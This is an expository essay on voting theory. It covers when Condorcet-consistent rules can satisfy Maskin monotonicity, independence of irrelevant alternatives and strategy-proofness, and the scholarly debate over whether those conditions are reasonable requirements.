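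This agreement does not extend to larger domains. Healy and Peress (2015), in *Preference domains and the monotonicity of condorcet extensions*, proved that monotonicity fails on every domain larger than the one containing all profiles with a Condorcet winner, up to the full domain. The reason why adding a single profile is enough is simple when ballots contain no ties. At the new profile, any winner x loses to some y by a majority. Suppose everyone who prefers y to x now puts y first. The resulting profile was already in the domain because y is its Condorcet winner, but monotonicity keeps x among the winners.

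Limiting which rankings voters may submit doesn't make a Condorcet-consistent rule Maskin monotonic unless the limit prevents cycles. Suppose three voters may submit only abc, bca or cab, and each submits a different one. Majorities then prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. If a is among the winners, the voter with bca can switch to cab without raising anything above a, since a was last. Maskin monotonicity requires a to remain a winner, but c now has two of the three first places, so Condorcet consistency requires c to be the only winner. By the same reasoning, neither b nor c can win in the original cycle.

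### The rule that works on the most domains

If no rule satisfies all the attractive conditions on every domain, one can ask which rule satisfies them on the widest range of domains. Dasgupta and Maskin answered this question in work first circulated in 1998 and published in 2008. They say a rule *works well* on a set of rankings if it satisfies the Pareto principle, anonymity, neutrality, contraction IIA and decisiveness on that set. A decisive rule selects exactly one winner, except in ties that almost never occur.

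They make "almost never" precise by treating the electorate as a continuum, with one voter for each point between 0 and 1, and measuring shares of the electorate instead of counting voters. Two candidates tie under majority rule only if exactly half the voters prefer each. The definition of decisiveness ignores a finite list of such exceptional shares. Earlier theorems had avoided ties by assuming an odd number of voters, but they remark that this assumption presumably holds only half the time.

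Their theorem has two parts. First, majority rule works well on every set of rankings on which some voting rule works well. Second, suppose majority rule works well on a set of rankings, and another rule disagrees with it at some non-exceptional profile on that set. Then there is a set of rankings on which majority rule works well and the other rule does not.

Dasgupta and Maskin use an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries to show how other rules fall short. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third. Another 35 per cent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and the remaining 25 per cent rank them Kasich, Rubio, Trump. No voter ranks Trump second, so majority cycles cannot occur. Plurality elects Trump, although he would lose to either rival alone. A runoff eliminates Kasich and elects Rubio, although Kasich would beat Rubio with 65 per cent of the vote.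 Majority rule elects Kasich, who still wins if either of the others withdraws.

To prove the first part, suppose that a rule works well on a set containing abc, bca and cab. Consider these two profiles:

| Profile | abc | bca | cab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Suppose the rule elects the candidate with 80 per cent support whenever two candidates run and voters split 80 to 20. In profile 1, c then beats a, and a beats b, in two-candidate elections. When all three run, a cannot win, because contraction IIA would require it to beat c in a two-candidate election. b cannot win either, because it would have to beat a. So c wins, and contraction IIA requires the rule to elect c over b too, where c has 60 per cent support.

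In profile 2, c again beats a by 80 to 20, and a beats b with 60 per cent by the previous result. So c must win again, and must also beat b in a contest between the two. But only 40 per cent now prefer c to b, and a neutral rule cannot favour the 60 per cent side in one contest and the 40 per cent side in another. If the rule instead elects the candidate with 20 per cent in an 80–20 split, the same profiles lead to the same contradiction with the sides reversed. The general proof divides voters into any number of equal groups and repeats this step, so it doesn't depend on these percentages.

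For the second part, take a rule that elects b over a when only 40 per cent of voters prefer b to a. Let 40 per cent of voters rank cba, 20 per cent cab and 40 per cent acb. Nobody ranks b first, so majority rule works well on these three rankings, and it elects c.

- The other rule cannot elect b, because everyone prefers c to b.
- It cannot elect a, which would then have to beat b alone, although the rule gives that contest to b.
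- It cannot elect c, which would then have to beat a alone. Since 40 per cent prefer a to c, neutrality requires the rule to elect a.

The theorem supports Condorcet-consistent rules as a group, because they agree wherever a Condorcet winner exists. It gives no reason to prefer minimax to Copeland's rule, for example. Under the theorem, a rule fails on a set of rankings if it violates one of the conditions at even one non-exceptional profile, however improbable, so the theorem does not show which rule fails least often.

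The result depends heavily on neutrality, the requirement that a rule treat candidates alike. Dasgupta and Maskin found that a different rule works on the most domains if a group may favour the status quo and breaks ties consistently. This rule fixes an order of precedence and chooses x over a lower-placed y unless everybody prefers y. Majority rule's special position therefore depends partly on neutrality, which is easier to defend for presidential elections than for constitutional amendments.

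### Adding strategy-proofness

In 2020 Dasgupta and Maskin added strategy-proofness to the list and proved that any rule satisfying all the conditions on some set of rankings must be majority rule on that set. Without strategy-proofness, other rules can satisfy the remaining conditions. With two candidates, for instance, one such rule elects the less popular candidate unless voters are unanimous.

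The proof first shows that a strategy-proof rule must follow the majority when there are two candidates. Suppose instead that b wins when 60 per cent prefer a. By anonymity and neutrality, a then wins when 60 per cent prefer b. But if a third of b's supporters, 20 per cent of the electorate, vote for a in that case, 60 per cent appear to prefer a and b wins, so those who misreported have gained. When there are more than two candidates, contraction IIA requires the winner to beat each rival in a two-candidate contest, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

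This proof uses a large coalition, but a longer version needs only arbitrarily small ones. It starts with splits close to 50–50 and moves to more lopsided ones in small steps. The theorem also covers rules that use ratings, because strategy-proofness and decisiveness make the winner depend only on rankings. A voter whose honest grades for two candidates are 8 and 7 out of ten has a reason to grade them 10 and 1.

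These results assume that even voters who lie submit one of the allowed rankings. A government can enforce this when it asks voters for a level of spending, but not in a presidential election, where false ballots may create a cycle that honest ones would not. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore extended majority rule by drawing a winner at random from the top cycle when there is no Condorcet winner. They proved that the extended rule remains strategy-proof if a coalition counts as gaining only when none of its members could end up worse off in the draw.

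That standard is lenient, because it doesn't count some misreports that raise a voter's expected utility. Suppose 40 per cent of voters rank abc, 35 per cent bac and 25 per cent cab, so that a is the Condorcet winner. If the 35 per cent report bca, they create a cycle, and each candidate wins with probability one third. By the theorem's standard they haven't gained, because their last choice c might win. But if they value b at 10, a at 2 and c at 0, their expected utility is 2 if they report honestly and 4 if they misreport.

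### Strategy-proof rules on the Condorcet profiles

In *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, Campbell and Kelly (2003) did not need to assume anonymity, neutrality or contraction IIA because they worked with a larger domain. They considered rules that select a single alternative at every profile with a Condorcet winner, and under which every alternative can win. For a finite set of at least three alternatives and an odd number of voters greater than one, they proved that majority rule is the only such rule that is strategy-proof and not a dictatorship.

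Majority rule is strategy-proof here. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and the members of a coalition all prefer y to x. They already vote for y against x, and x still wins. No other ballots from them can make y beat x, so y cannot become the Condorcet winner.

Excluding other rules is harder. Suppose a strategy-proof rule sometimes fails to elect an alternative that a majority ranks first. Campbell and Kelly keep that majority's ballots fixed. The remaining voters can then submit any ballots, because the majority's favourite stays the Condorcet winner whatever they do. Campbell and Kelly show that these voters can get any alternative elected. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, one of them must be a dictator within that group, and this voter is also a dictator at every Condorcet profile.

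A non-dictatorial rule must therefore elect any alternative with a majority of first places. Suppose it fails to elect some Condorcet winner x. Among the profiles where this happens, take one with the most first places for x. Some voter in this profile prefers x to the actual winner but does not rank x first. This voter could make x win by putting x first, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that many other rules are strategy-proof when all preferences are single-peaked. One such rule elects the leftmost of the voters' favourites, but it is not strategy-proof on the larger domain. Suppose a, b and c stand from left to right, two voters rank b first, and a third has the ranking cab, which is not single-peaked on this line. The rule elects b. If the third voter reports abc instead, the rule elects a, which that voter prefers to b. In both profiles, b is the Condorcet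 winner.

Campbell and Kelly acknowledged a drawback of using such a large domain. A voter cannot tell which ballots are admissible, because whether one voter's ballot keeps the profile within the domain depends on everyone else's ballots.

Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, allowed the winner to depend on chance. They required that voters never gain expected utility by lying, whatever utilities fit their rankings, and that each alternative be certain to win at some profile. On the Condorcet profiles, for odd numbers of voters, the only rules that meet both requirements are mixtures of majority rule and *random dictatorship*, which elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. One such mixture elects the Condorcet winner with probability 70 per cent and otherwise uses random dictatorship.

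If the domain grows any further while remaining suitably connected, only random dictatorships qualify. The three-voter cycle shows why the 70–30 mixture fails. If each voter is equally likely to be drawn, each has a 10 per cent chance of deciding the outcome. Two voters prefer c to a. If both put c first, the same alternatives remain above a on every ballot, so strategy-proofness keeps a's probability unchanged. But c is now the Condorcet winner, so a can win only through the draw, with probability 10 per cent. The same reasoning limits b and c to 10 per cent each at the cycle, so the three probabilities total only 30 per cent instead of the required 100. Healy and Peress's result on monotonicity therefore has a close parallel for strategy-proofness, even with lotteries.

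For an even number of voters, Brandt and colleagues add a fixed ranking that breaks majority ties and obtain the corresponding results.

### Where the Borda count satisfies independence

Majority comparison always satisfies pairwise IIA, but it can produce cycles unless the domain of preferences is restricted. The Borda count, which always produces a ranking, needs a restricted domain to satisfy pairwise IIA. Martin Barbie, Clemens Puppe and Attila Tasnádi identified the domains on which it does so in 2006, and Markström, Riis and Zhou restate their result in *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024). The simplest such domain with three possible favourites consists of abc, bca and cab, the rankings of Condorcet's cycle.

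Let p, q and r be the shares of voters with abc, bca and cab, so that p + q + r = 1. The average points per voter are:

- a: 2p + r
- b: p + 2q
- c: q + 2r

The Borda score of a minus that of b is p + r − 2q, which equals 1 − 3q. Only the voters with bca prefer b to a, so q is the share of voters who prefer b to a. The Borda ranking of a and b therefore depends only on voters' preferences between those two, as pairwise IIA requires, and a ranks above b when more than two thirds of voters prefer a. The same threshold applies to b over c and to c over a. The three shares add to 2, so they cannot all exceed two thirds, and no cycle arises.

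When the shares are 35, 33 and 32 per cent, the Borda count ranks a above b and b above c, even though 65 per cent prefer c to a. If b withdraws, c beats a in a recount. On these rankings, the Borda count therefore satisfies pairwise IIA but violates contraction IIA, so the example does not contradict Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem.

In general, the alternatives must fall into blocks that everyone ranks in the same order. Within each block, voters' rankings must all be rotations of a single ranking, or there must be at most two different rankings. Barbie and his co-authors called such domains *hierarchically cyclic*. They are hard to find in politics. Residents along a one-way ring road might have such preferences about where to put a post office if each wants the shortest drive to it.

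Markström and colleagues compared the largest domains on which different rules satisfy the two versions of independence. For nine candidates, their formulas give these results:

| Rule and condition | What the rankings must satisfy | Most rankings allowed | Possible favourites in a largest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, contraction IIA | In every three, one candidate is never first | 256 | 2 |
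| Borda count, contraction IIA | In every three, one candidate always has the same place | 16 | at most 2 |
| Borda count, pairwise IIA | Hierarchically cyclic | 27 | 3 |

There are also 256 single-peaked rankings of nine candidates, but in these any of the nine can be a voter's favourite. When plurality satisfies contraction IIA on a set of rankings this large, it is only because voters rank at most two different candidates first.

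### Pairwise justifiability

Contraction IIA concerns changes in the list of candidates when the profile is fixed, while Maskin monotonicity concerns changes in the profile when the list is fixed. In *Condorcet consistency and pairwise justifiability under variable agendas*, Barberà, Berga and colleagues (2024) cover both kinds of change with a single principle for rules that name one winner. If a rule elects x in one situation and y in another, and both were available both times, *pairwise justifiability* requires at least one voter to have raised some alternative relative to x. This is Maskin monotonicity when the list is fixed and rankings contain no ties, and contraction IIA when the profile is fixed and every list is possible.

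The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives even where majority cycles are impossible. When three voters rank abc and two rank bca, it elects b, but if c withdraws it elects a, although no voter's ranking of a and b has changed.

Barberà and colleagues proved that, for anonymous and neutral rules, pairwise justifiability is equivalent to Condorcet consistency on several domains, including the set of all profiles that have a Condorcet winner for every list under consideration and the set of single-peaked profiles among them. The proof that Condorcet consistency implies pairwise justifiability is short. If x is the Condorcet winner in one situation and y in another, a majority prefers x to y in the first and a majority prefers y to x in the second, so at least one voter has raised y relative to x.

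For the other direction, suppose x wins although two of three voters prefer y to x. Move x and y to the top of every ballot, keep each voter's order between them, and put the other alternatives in one common order. No alternative has moved from below x to above it, so x must still win by Maskin monotonicity. The next table shows only the top two places on each ballot.

| Step | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner |
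|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | xy | yx | yx | x |
| Swap the names x and y | yx | xy | xy | y, by neutrality |
| Voters 1 and 2 exchange ballots | xy | yx | xy | y, by anonymity |
| Voter 3 raises y | xy | yx | yx | y, by pairwise justifiability |

The last profile is the same as the first, so both x and y would have to win it. The full proof needs a domain rich enough to contain the intermediate profiles. For single-peaked preferences, the proof uses a different construction, because moving x and y to the top can produce preferences that are not single-peaked.

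This equivalence gives people who care more about consistency between decisions than about majorities some reason to accept Condorcet's principle, but only when there is a Condorcet winner. When there is a majority cycle, contraction IIA already makes pairwise justifiability impossible for an anonymous and neutral rule that must also choose from every pair.

### How often a Condorcet winner exists

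If three voters ranked three candidates independently and every ranking were equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible profiles, or 5.6 per cent, would have no Condorcet winner. As the number of voters grows, the share approaches about 8.8 per cent. Real preferences are not random in this way, and shared views about left and right should make cycles rarer.

Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that Condorcet winners nearly always exist in actual elections, though they give no overall percentage. They cite a study by Sergey Popov, Anna Popova and Michel Regenwetter that found "virtually no trace of a Condorcet paradox" in presidential elections at the American Psychological Association, and a survey of further evidence by William Gehrlein. They suggest that Condorcet may have done himself an injustice by drawing attention to the one theoretical weakness of majority rule. Brandt and colleagues also say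 there is strong evidence that real elections usually have a Condorcet winner.

Single-peakedness is harder to defend as a description of a whole electorate. Markström and colleagues point out that even where most people vote along a left-right line, we should expect some not to. They cite Patrick Egan's work on issues where voters' preferences have two peaks, and research by Christian List and colleagues on how deliberation may bring a group's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

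A Condorcet winner can exist even when some voters' preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose 1,000 voters have single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every rival by at least 100 votes among them, and 50 other voters have unusual rankings. Even if all 50 oppose that candidate in every contest, the candidate still wins each by at least 50 votes. So the evidence that Condorcet winners are common is compatible with doubts that a single political line describes voters' preferences.

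The evidence is less reassuring about strategic voting, because it comes from ballots people have cast and is a poor guide to how they might vote under a Condorcet-consistent rule. In the example with groups of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, the honest rankings fit on a line and have a Condorcet winner, but one group can create a cycle by moving its second choice to last place. Whether voters would do so depends on what they know about one another's rankings and on how the rule treats the cycle.

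## The argument over whether the two conditions are good requirements, 1951 to 2025

Where majority cycles can occur, a Condorcet-consistent rule must violate both pairwise IIA and Maskin monotonicity. How much this counts against the rule depends on whether there is good reason to want either condition. Arrow called his own conditions value judgements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have written surprisingly little to justify his independence condition.

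### Intuitions about independence

Most people accept a ban on dictators as soon as they hear of it, but Brian Barry and Russell Hardin wrote in 1982 that "nobody has any immediate views" on whether pairwise IIA is desirable. The political theorist Mackie (2003) argued in *Is democracy meaningless?*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, that writers who call independence obvious are usually defending contraction IIA instead.

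Contraction IIA has some appeal when applied to a single person's choices. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, argues that we could not make sense of people's choices without assuming it. He considers someone who prefers cold war to disarmament when hot war is possible, but prefers disarmament when hot war is impossible. He answers that this person is choosing between different things in the two cases, because disarming under threat of attack amounts to surrender and disarming without that threat does not.

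An electorate's choice cannot be explained this way. If a rule elects a in the three-voter cycle and b then withdraws, c defeats a even though no voter's view of a or c has changed. Defending contraction IIA also does not by itself defend Arrow's condition.

Mackie tests Arrow's condition with the example of a reception that can serve only one drink. Five guests from the business school rank the drinks beer, coffee, water, tea, milk, pop. Four from the law school put coffee first and beer second, with the rest in the same order. Beer wins the Borda count by 41 points to 40. Then four teetotal theologians replace the lawyers. They also prefer coffee to beer, but they rank beer last, and coffee wins by 40 to 25. Pairwise IIA forbids this reversal because the guests still prefer beer to coffee by five to four, but Mackie sees nothing wrong with it.

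Dowding replies by adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks all four between beer and coffee, and the theologians rank them all below beer. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 to 56, and the theologians still have nothing to drink. Our sympathy for them doesn't depend on how many drinks are listed, so the Borda count can't be measuring the reason for it. Dowding would protect them with a special right instead. The example is a good argument against the Borda count as a remedy, but it does little to defend pairwise IIA, because we still sympathize with the theologians partly because they prefer every soft drink to beer.

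Mackie returned to the subject in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009), reporting that almost all participants in experiments on collective choice reject the condition in concrete cases. This makes the condition hard to present as common sense, though it doesn't prove it wrong.

### Economy of information

In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow gave another reason for IIA. He wrote that one could ideally observe people's preferences among the available alternatives, but not their preferences among unavailable ones. Pairwise IIA, however, also excludes preferences about available alternatives outside the pair being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Mackie's objection with the American presidential election of 2000. The condition requires a comparison of Gore with Bush to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which hardly anyone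 would mind. It also requires the comparison to ignore what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose place in their rankings was as easy to observe as any other candidate's.

Mackie pointed out that Arrow's framework already rules out using strength of preference, because its only inputs are rankings. People often describe pairwise IIA as this ban, but it adds a further restriction by excluding part of the rankings.

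A better argument for pairwise IIA is that it reduces the information a committee has to collect. A committee whose method satisfies it can compare x with y by asking each member only how they rank those two, whereas the Borda count and Copeland's rule also need the members' views on every other option. This saves considerable work when there are dozens of possible policies, but none in an election where voters have already handed in complete rankings.

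Even then, a defender can say that the extra information depends on who draws up the list. In Dowding's example, an organiser who wants alcohol can defeat the theologians under the Borda count by adding the four drinks. If the theologians expect this, they can rank beer below the other alcoholic drinks, and coffee wins again by 56 to 45. Neither tactic affects a direct vote between beer and coffee.

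### Spoilers and the Republican primaries

A spoiler is a losing candidate whose presence changes who wins. In *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (2020), Maskin called protection against vote-splitting the most attractive feature of independence. His *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024) adapts an example that he and Amartya Sen published in 2016. Like Dasgupta and Maskin's example, it draws on that year's Republican primaries, but the voters have different rankings.

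| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

Plurality rule elects Trump with 40 per cent of the vote, although Kasich would beat Trump by 60 to 40 and Rubio by 75 to 25 head-to-head. Kasich loses because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

Now suppose Rubio's supporters change their ranking to Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Then 60 per cent of voters rank Kasich first, and any reasonable method ranks him above Trump. No voter has changed the order of Kasich and Trump, so under pairwise IIA Kasich must also rank above Trump in the original profile.

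Arrow's condition applies to a fixed list of candidates, so applying it to candidates who enter or withdraw requires a further assumption. Maskin treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last. Under this assumption, a candidate is a spoiler if the winner changes from one rival to another when some voters move that candidate from last place to first and change nothing else.

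The example is a good argument against plurality. It is also an argument against runoffs if the groups of 25 and 35 per cent swap sizes. Trump and Rubio then reach the second round, where Trump wins by 65 to 35, although Kasich would still beat either of them.

But the example gives no reason to insist on pairwise IIA. Kasich is the Condorcet winner, so every Condorcet-consistent rule elects him, though all of these rules violate the condition. The Borda count elects him too, with 135 points per hundred voters to Trump's 115 and Rubio's 50. Maskin agrees that the condition is stronger than it needs to be to prevent spoilers, and also objects that it stops a social ranking from reflecting strength of preference.

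Condorcet-consistent rules exclude every spoiler of Maskin's kind if there is a Condorcet winner before the new candidate enters. Suppose everyone ranks the newcomer last, and then fewer than half the voters move the newcomer to first place. The old Condorcet winner beats the newcomer and still beats everyone else, so the old winner still wins. If more than half make the move, the newcomer wins and is therefore not a spoiler. In *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, Grofman proved that a scheme always selects the Condorcet winner if it follows the majority between two alternatives and satisfies a form of independence under which its winner must also win each two-way contest.

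Spoilers are harder to avoid in cycles, because a new candidate can take second places as well as first places. In the cycle with groups of 35, 33 and 32 per cent, minimax elects a when b runs, but would elect c if b did not. No method that picks a single winner and follows the majority between two candidates can avoid such spoilers, and that includes plurality and the Borda count.

The defeats of c and Kasich still differ. If c's supporters complain about b, one can answer that 68 per cent of the voters prefer b to c. Kasich's supporters could not be given that answer under plurality, since only 25 per cent prefer Rubio to him. The spoiler argument therefore supports a weaker demand, that a newcomer who loses should not make another candidate lose unless a majority prefers the newcomer to that candidate. With three candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule meets this demand, because a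 candidate who would win without the newcomer and who also beats the newcomer is the Condorcet winner. With more candidates, the demand is harder to meet.

### Patty and Penn's defence

*The Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (Patty and Penn 2015) restates pairwise IIA in terms of a single voter. If only one voter changes their ranking, and moves only one alternative, the social comparison of any two other alternatives must stay the same. On an unrestricted domain this is equivalent to Arrow's condition, because any larger change that preserves everyone's order of x and y can be broken into such moves.

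They illustrate a violation with a two-voter Borda count example, which compares the first and last rows of this table. The middle row shows the step where only one voter has changed.

| Ballots | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc, bca | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| acb, bca | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| acb, bac | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Between the first two rows, voter 1 eliminates b's lead over a by moving c. Voter 1 prefers a to b, so a voter whose true ranking is abc benefits from this lie. Between the last two rows, voter 2's move puts a ahead. Voter 2 prefers b to a, so voter 2 would benefit from the reverse change, reporting bca when the true ranking is bac.

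The same reasoning applies to every violation with strict rankings. Some voter can change how two alternatives compare by moving a third on their ballot. Since the voter ranks the two the same way on both ballots, they must prefer the comparison that one of the ballots produces. This argument is more specific than Blin's general appeal to manipulation because it identifies which voter has improper influence and over which comparison.

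One objection is that any method which removes this influence and still returns a ranking at every profile must violate the Pareto principle or have a dictator. Patty and Penn do not deny this. They keep independence as a reasonable demand, accept that collective preferences will sometimes be cyclic, and ask how a group can legitimately choose one outcome when they are. On this approach, a Condorcet-consistent rule has two stages. The first compares alternatives by pairwise majority, which satisfies independence. The second turns any cycle in those verdicts into a decision, which violates it. Their defence of independence is therefore no reason to abandon Condorcet's principle, but a designer must justify the second stage.

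### A new world and a new order

The economist Ian Little made a more radical objection in 1952. He wrote that if tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and that nobody requires the change in the order to correspond to the change in the world. His objection seemed to support Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson's earlier approach to social welfare, which started from one profile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen and later Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin clarified that a function can accept every profile and still meet Little's objection, provided that no condition links its results at different profiles.

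Little's objection would remove both conflicts with Condorcet consistency, because they arise entirely from requiring the result at one profile to constrain the result at another. At any single profile, a rule can rank a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and rank the alternatives in some way if there isn't.

Little's objection goes too far for voting rules. Anonymity also links different profiles, and so does May's requirement that added support for an alternative should help it. Anyone who wants either requirement already accepts that the social orders for different profiles should sometimes be related. An electorate must also choose its rule before it knows how people will vote, which was Arrow's reason for considering many profiles. Little's point is a better reason to question each proposed link between profiles than to reject all of them.

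Arrow's problem can arise even within a single profile. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem that replace pairwise IIA with neutrality inside one profile. This condition requires a rule to rank two pairs of alternatives the same way if each voter ranks both pairs the same way. If the rule also treats voters equally, it must declare a three-way tie in the three-voter cycle. Each of the three contests ends 2 to 1, so ranking a above b would also require ranking b above c and c above a, which is impossible. Samuelson ridiculed this kind of neutrality with an example about redistributing chocolate, in which it matters who already has some. His criticism has less force in an election, where most people want a rule to ignore the candidates' names.

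### The information that independence discards

Sen thought that Arrow's requirements were too demanding for the little information they allowed. In 1970 he extended Arrow's framework by replacing each person's ranking with a numerical utility for each alternative. An impossibility still follows unless one person's gains can be compared with another's. Such comparisons allow methods like adding up utilities.

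Adding up utilities still satisfies a form of independence, because the totals for x and y depend only on the utilities of x and y. Sen's escape therefore keeps independence and drops the restriction to rankings. Together, the two restrictions leave only the information about which of x and y each person prefers. If ballots contain only rankings, any further evidence about how people regard x and y must come from where they place the other alternatives, and pairwise IIA excludes that evidence. Arrow would have resisted Sen's escape, since he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's.

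Fleurbaey found a case in which information about other alternatives matters even though nobody measures utility. In state S, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. In state T, Bob has given Ann one apple and one orange. Both always want more fruit, so Ann prefers T and Bob prefers S.

Suppose Ann and Bob both like the two baskets in S equally, and both think Bob's basket in T is worse than Ann's. Then S is free of envy and T is not, which is a reason to rank S higher. With other tastes, they could both like the two baskets in T equally and think Ann's basket in S is worse than Bob's, which is a reason to rank T higher. Ann prefers T to S and Bob prefers S to T in both cases, so pairwise IIA requires the same social ranking in both. To tell which state is free of envy, we have to know how Ann and Bob would feel about swapping baskets, and those swaps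 are alternatives other than S and T.

Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition that also lets the comparison of x and y depend on which options each person finds exactly as good as x or as y. This helps with dividing fruit, but it doesn't help a Condorcet-consistent rule when voters submit strict rankings, because then no voter ranks two candidates as equally good and the weaker condition is the same as Arrow's.

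### Saari on irrational voters

Saari makes a different complaint about lost information in *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*. A method that treats each pair separately ignores whether a voter's preferences fit together into a ranking. If three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. Three voters with cyclic preferences could produce the same totals, if two preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, and the third preferred the opposite on every pair. A cycle would be the fair result for those voters, because two of the three have those cyclic preferences.

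Saari concludes that pairwise IIA in effect cancels the assumption that voters are rational, and that we should therefore expect Arrow's theorem rather than be troubled by it. He extends the criticism to the Condorcet winner, who is also determined by separate pairwise votes.

He is right that pairwise totals do not reveal whether voters are rational. But this doesn't favor the Borda count, which he offers as a method for rational voters only. Borda proved that an alternative's points equal its total votes across all pairwise contests, so the points can be calculated from the same totals. Rational and confused voters alike give a, b and c 3 points each. Borda's followers and Condorcet's disagreed over whether votes about c should affect how a ranks against b, and the example of the confused voters doesn't resolve that disagreement.

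### Graded ballots

Voters could also give each candidate a grade, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. With an odd number of voters, *median grading* ranks candidates by their middle grade. It returns a ranking at every profile, has no dictator when there are at least three voters, and satisfies independence in the sense that the comparison of x and y depends only on their grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this idea into majority judgment. Arrow acknowledged the possibility in a 2012 interview, saying that grading "changes the nature of voting".

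It also abandons majority rule, even between two candidates:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | excellent | poor | poor | poor |
| b | good | terrible | good | good |

Voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b, but b has the higher median.

No other way of counting grades would reconcile independence with Condorcet's principle. Suppose the three voters in the cycle grade their first choice excellent, their second good and their third acceptable. If they all lower c to poor, a becomes the Condorcet winner and must rank above b. The grades of a and b have not changed, so independence requires that a ranked above b before as well. The same argument puts b above c and c above a, which is impossible in a ranking. Graded ballots therefore offer a way out of Arrow's theorem only to people willing to give up Condorcet consistency.

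They also depend on a shared understanding of the grades. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, a list of grades carries no more information than a list of rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies.

### Riker, Mackie and the will of the people

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that elections can't reveal a popular will. In Dowding's account of the argument, Arrow's theorem implies that no method gives the one true representation of voters' preferences, so the result depends on the method as much as on the voters. Even if we settled on a method by convention, we could never be sure that a result reflected what voters sincerely wanted, because they can manipulate every method. Riker thought the only proper purpose of voting was to let people remove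 bad officials.

Mackie attacked this argument at nearly every step. He argued that if nobody has justified pairwise IIA, violating it does not make a method unfair. He also argued that cycles are absent or trivial among large electorates, and that the common voting rules tend to agree when researchers apply them to real preferences. Against Riker's argument about manipulation, he objected that even if undetected manipulation is possible in any one election, it does not follow that it could have happened in all of them together.

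Dowding accepts some of this but still thinks Riker has a point, because rejecting independence leaves several methods in contention and the voters' rankings don't determine which is correct. Among Condorcet-consistent rules, this problem arises only when there is no Condorcet winner. Between these rules and the Borda count, it can arise even when there is one, since the Borda count can reject even a majority's first choice. A democrat who defends election results as the will of the people therefore needs an argument for one of these standards, and Arrow's theorem does not rule one out.

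Riker's criticism also applies to his own modest version of democracy. If results were arbitrary, officials would have little reason to behave well. Dowding replies on Riker's behalf that "arbitrary" does not mean random, and that it is enough if bad officials are more likely than good ones to lose. This defence requires votes to carry some reliable information about what voters think. Ingham (2013) goes further and argues that the paradoxes are more troubling for theories that give citizens a limited role, such as Riker's, than for direct democracy. Patty and Penn reject both Riker's pessimism and the attempts to explain the theorems away. In their view, people need democratic institutions because goals conflict and no procedure can reconcile them without some sacrifice.

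### Is Maskin monotonicity desirable in itself?

Economists usually encounter Maskin monotonicity as a test of whether a rule is Nash-implementable. Amorós also recommends it as "a desirable property in itself", arguing that a winning alternative should keep winning unless it has become less desirable for somebody. The profile change that proves the conflict with Condorcet consistency is a good test of this idea. Voter 2 changes from bca to cba, while the other two voters keep abc and cab.

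| Contest | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | a wins 2–1 | a wins 2–1 |
| c against a | c wins 2–1 | c wins 2–1 |
| b against c | b wins 2–1 | c wins 2–1 |

Suppose a wins before the change. Voter 2 still ranks a last afterwards, and a gets as many votes as before in both its contests. If a now loses, its supporters can fairly object that it has done nothing wrong. Amorós would agree and say that a should still win.

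But a's claim to win always depended partly on how c compared with b. Two of the three voters preferred c to a all along, and the best argument for choosing a anyway was that c lost to b. After the change, c beats both a and b, so that argument no longer holds. Nobody thinks a sports league is unfair because its leader can lose the title on a day it doesn't play, when a rival beats a third team.

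One can object that candidates are not teams, and that a contest between b and c has no bearing on whether a should win. This repeats the dispute over Arrow's pairwise IIA, which also keeps a's standing against b and against c fixed when voter 2 swaps b and c. Someone who rejects pairwise IIA because third alternatives can matter would need a separate reason to insist on Maskin monotonicity.

Part of the appeal of Amorós's description probably comes from the weaker condition that a winner should not lose when voters raise it and keep the other alternatives in the same order. Minimax and Copeland's rule both satisfy this condition, since the change can only improve the winner's results and worsen its rivals'. Maskin monotonicity also applies when voters rearrange the rivals among themselves, which is the only kind of change in the table.

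The description also fits the formal condition badly when voters may be indifferent. If a voter who preferred a to b comes to like them equally, a has become less desirable relative to b in the ordinary sense, but the condition requires a to keep winning.

Amorós himself calculated that with 100 voters and three alternatives, a Maskin monotonic rule must sometimes elect an alternative even though 66 voters prefer the same other alternative. He calls this an undesirable property and "the price to pay" for monotonicity. It's hard to see why a voter should accept this for the sake of fairness to a, when the 66 voters also have a complaint about fairness.

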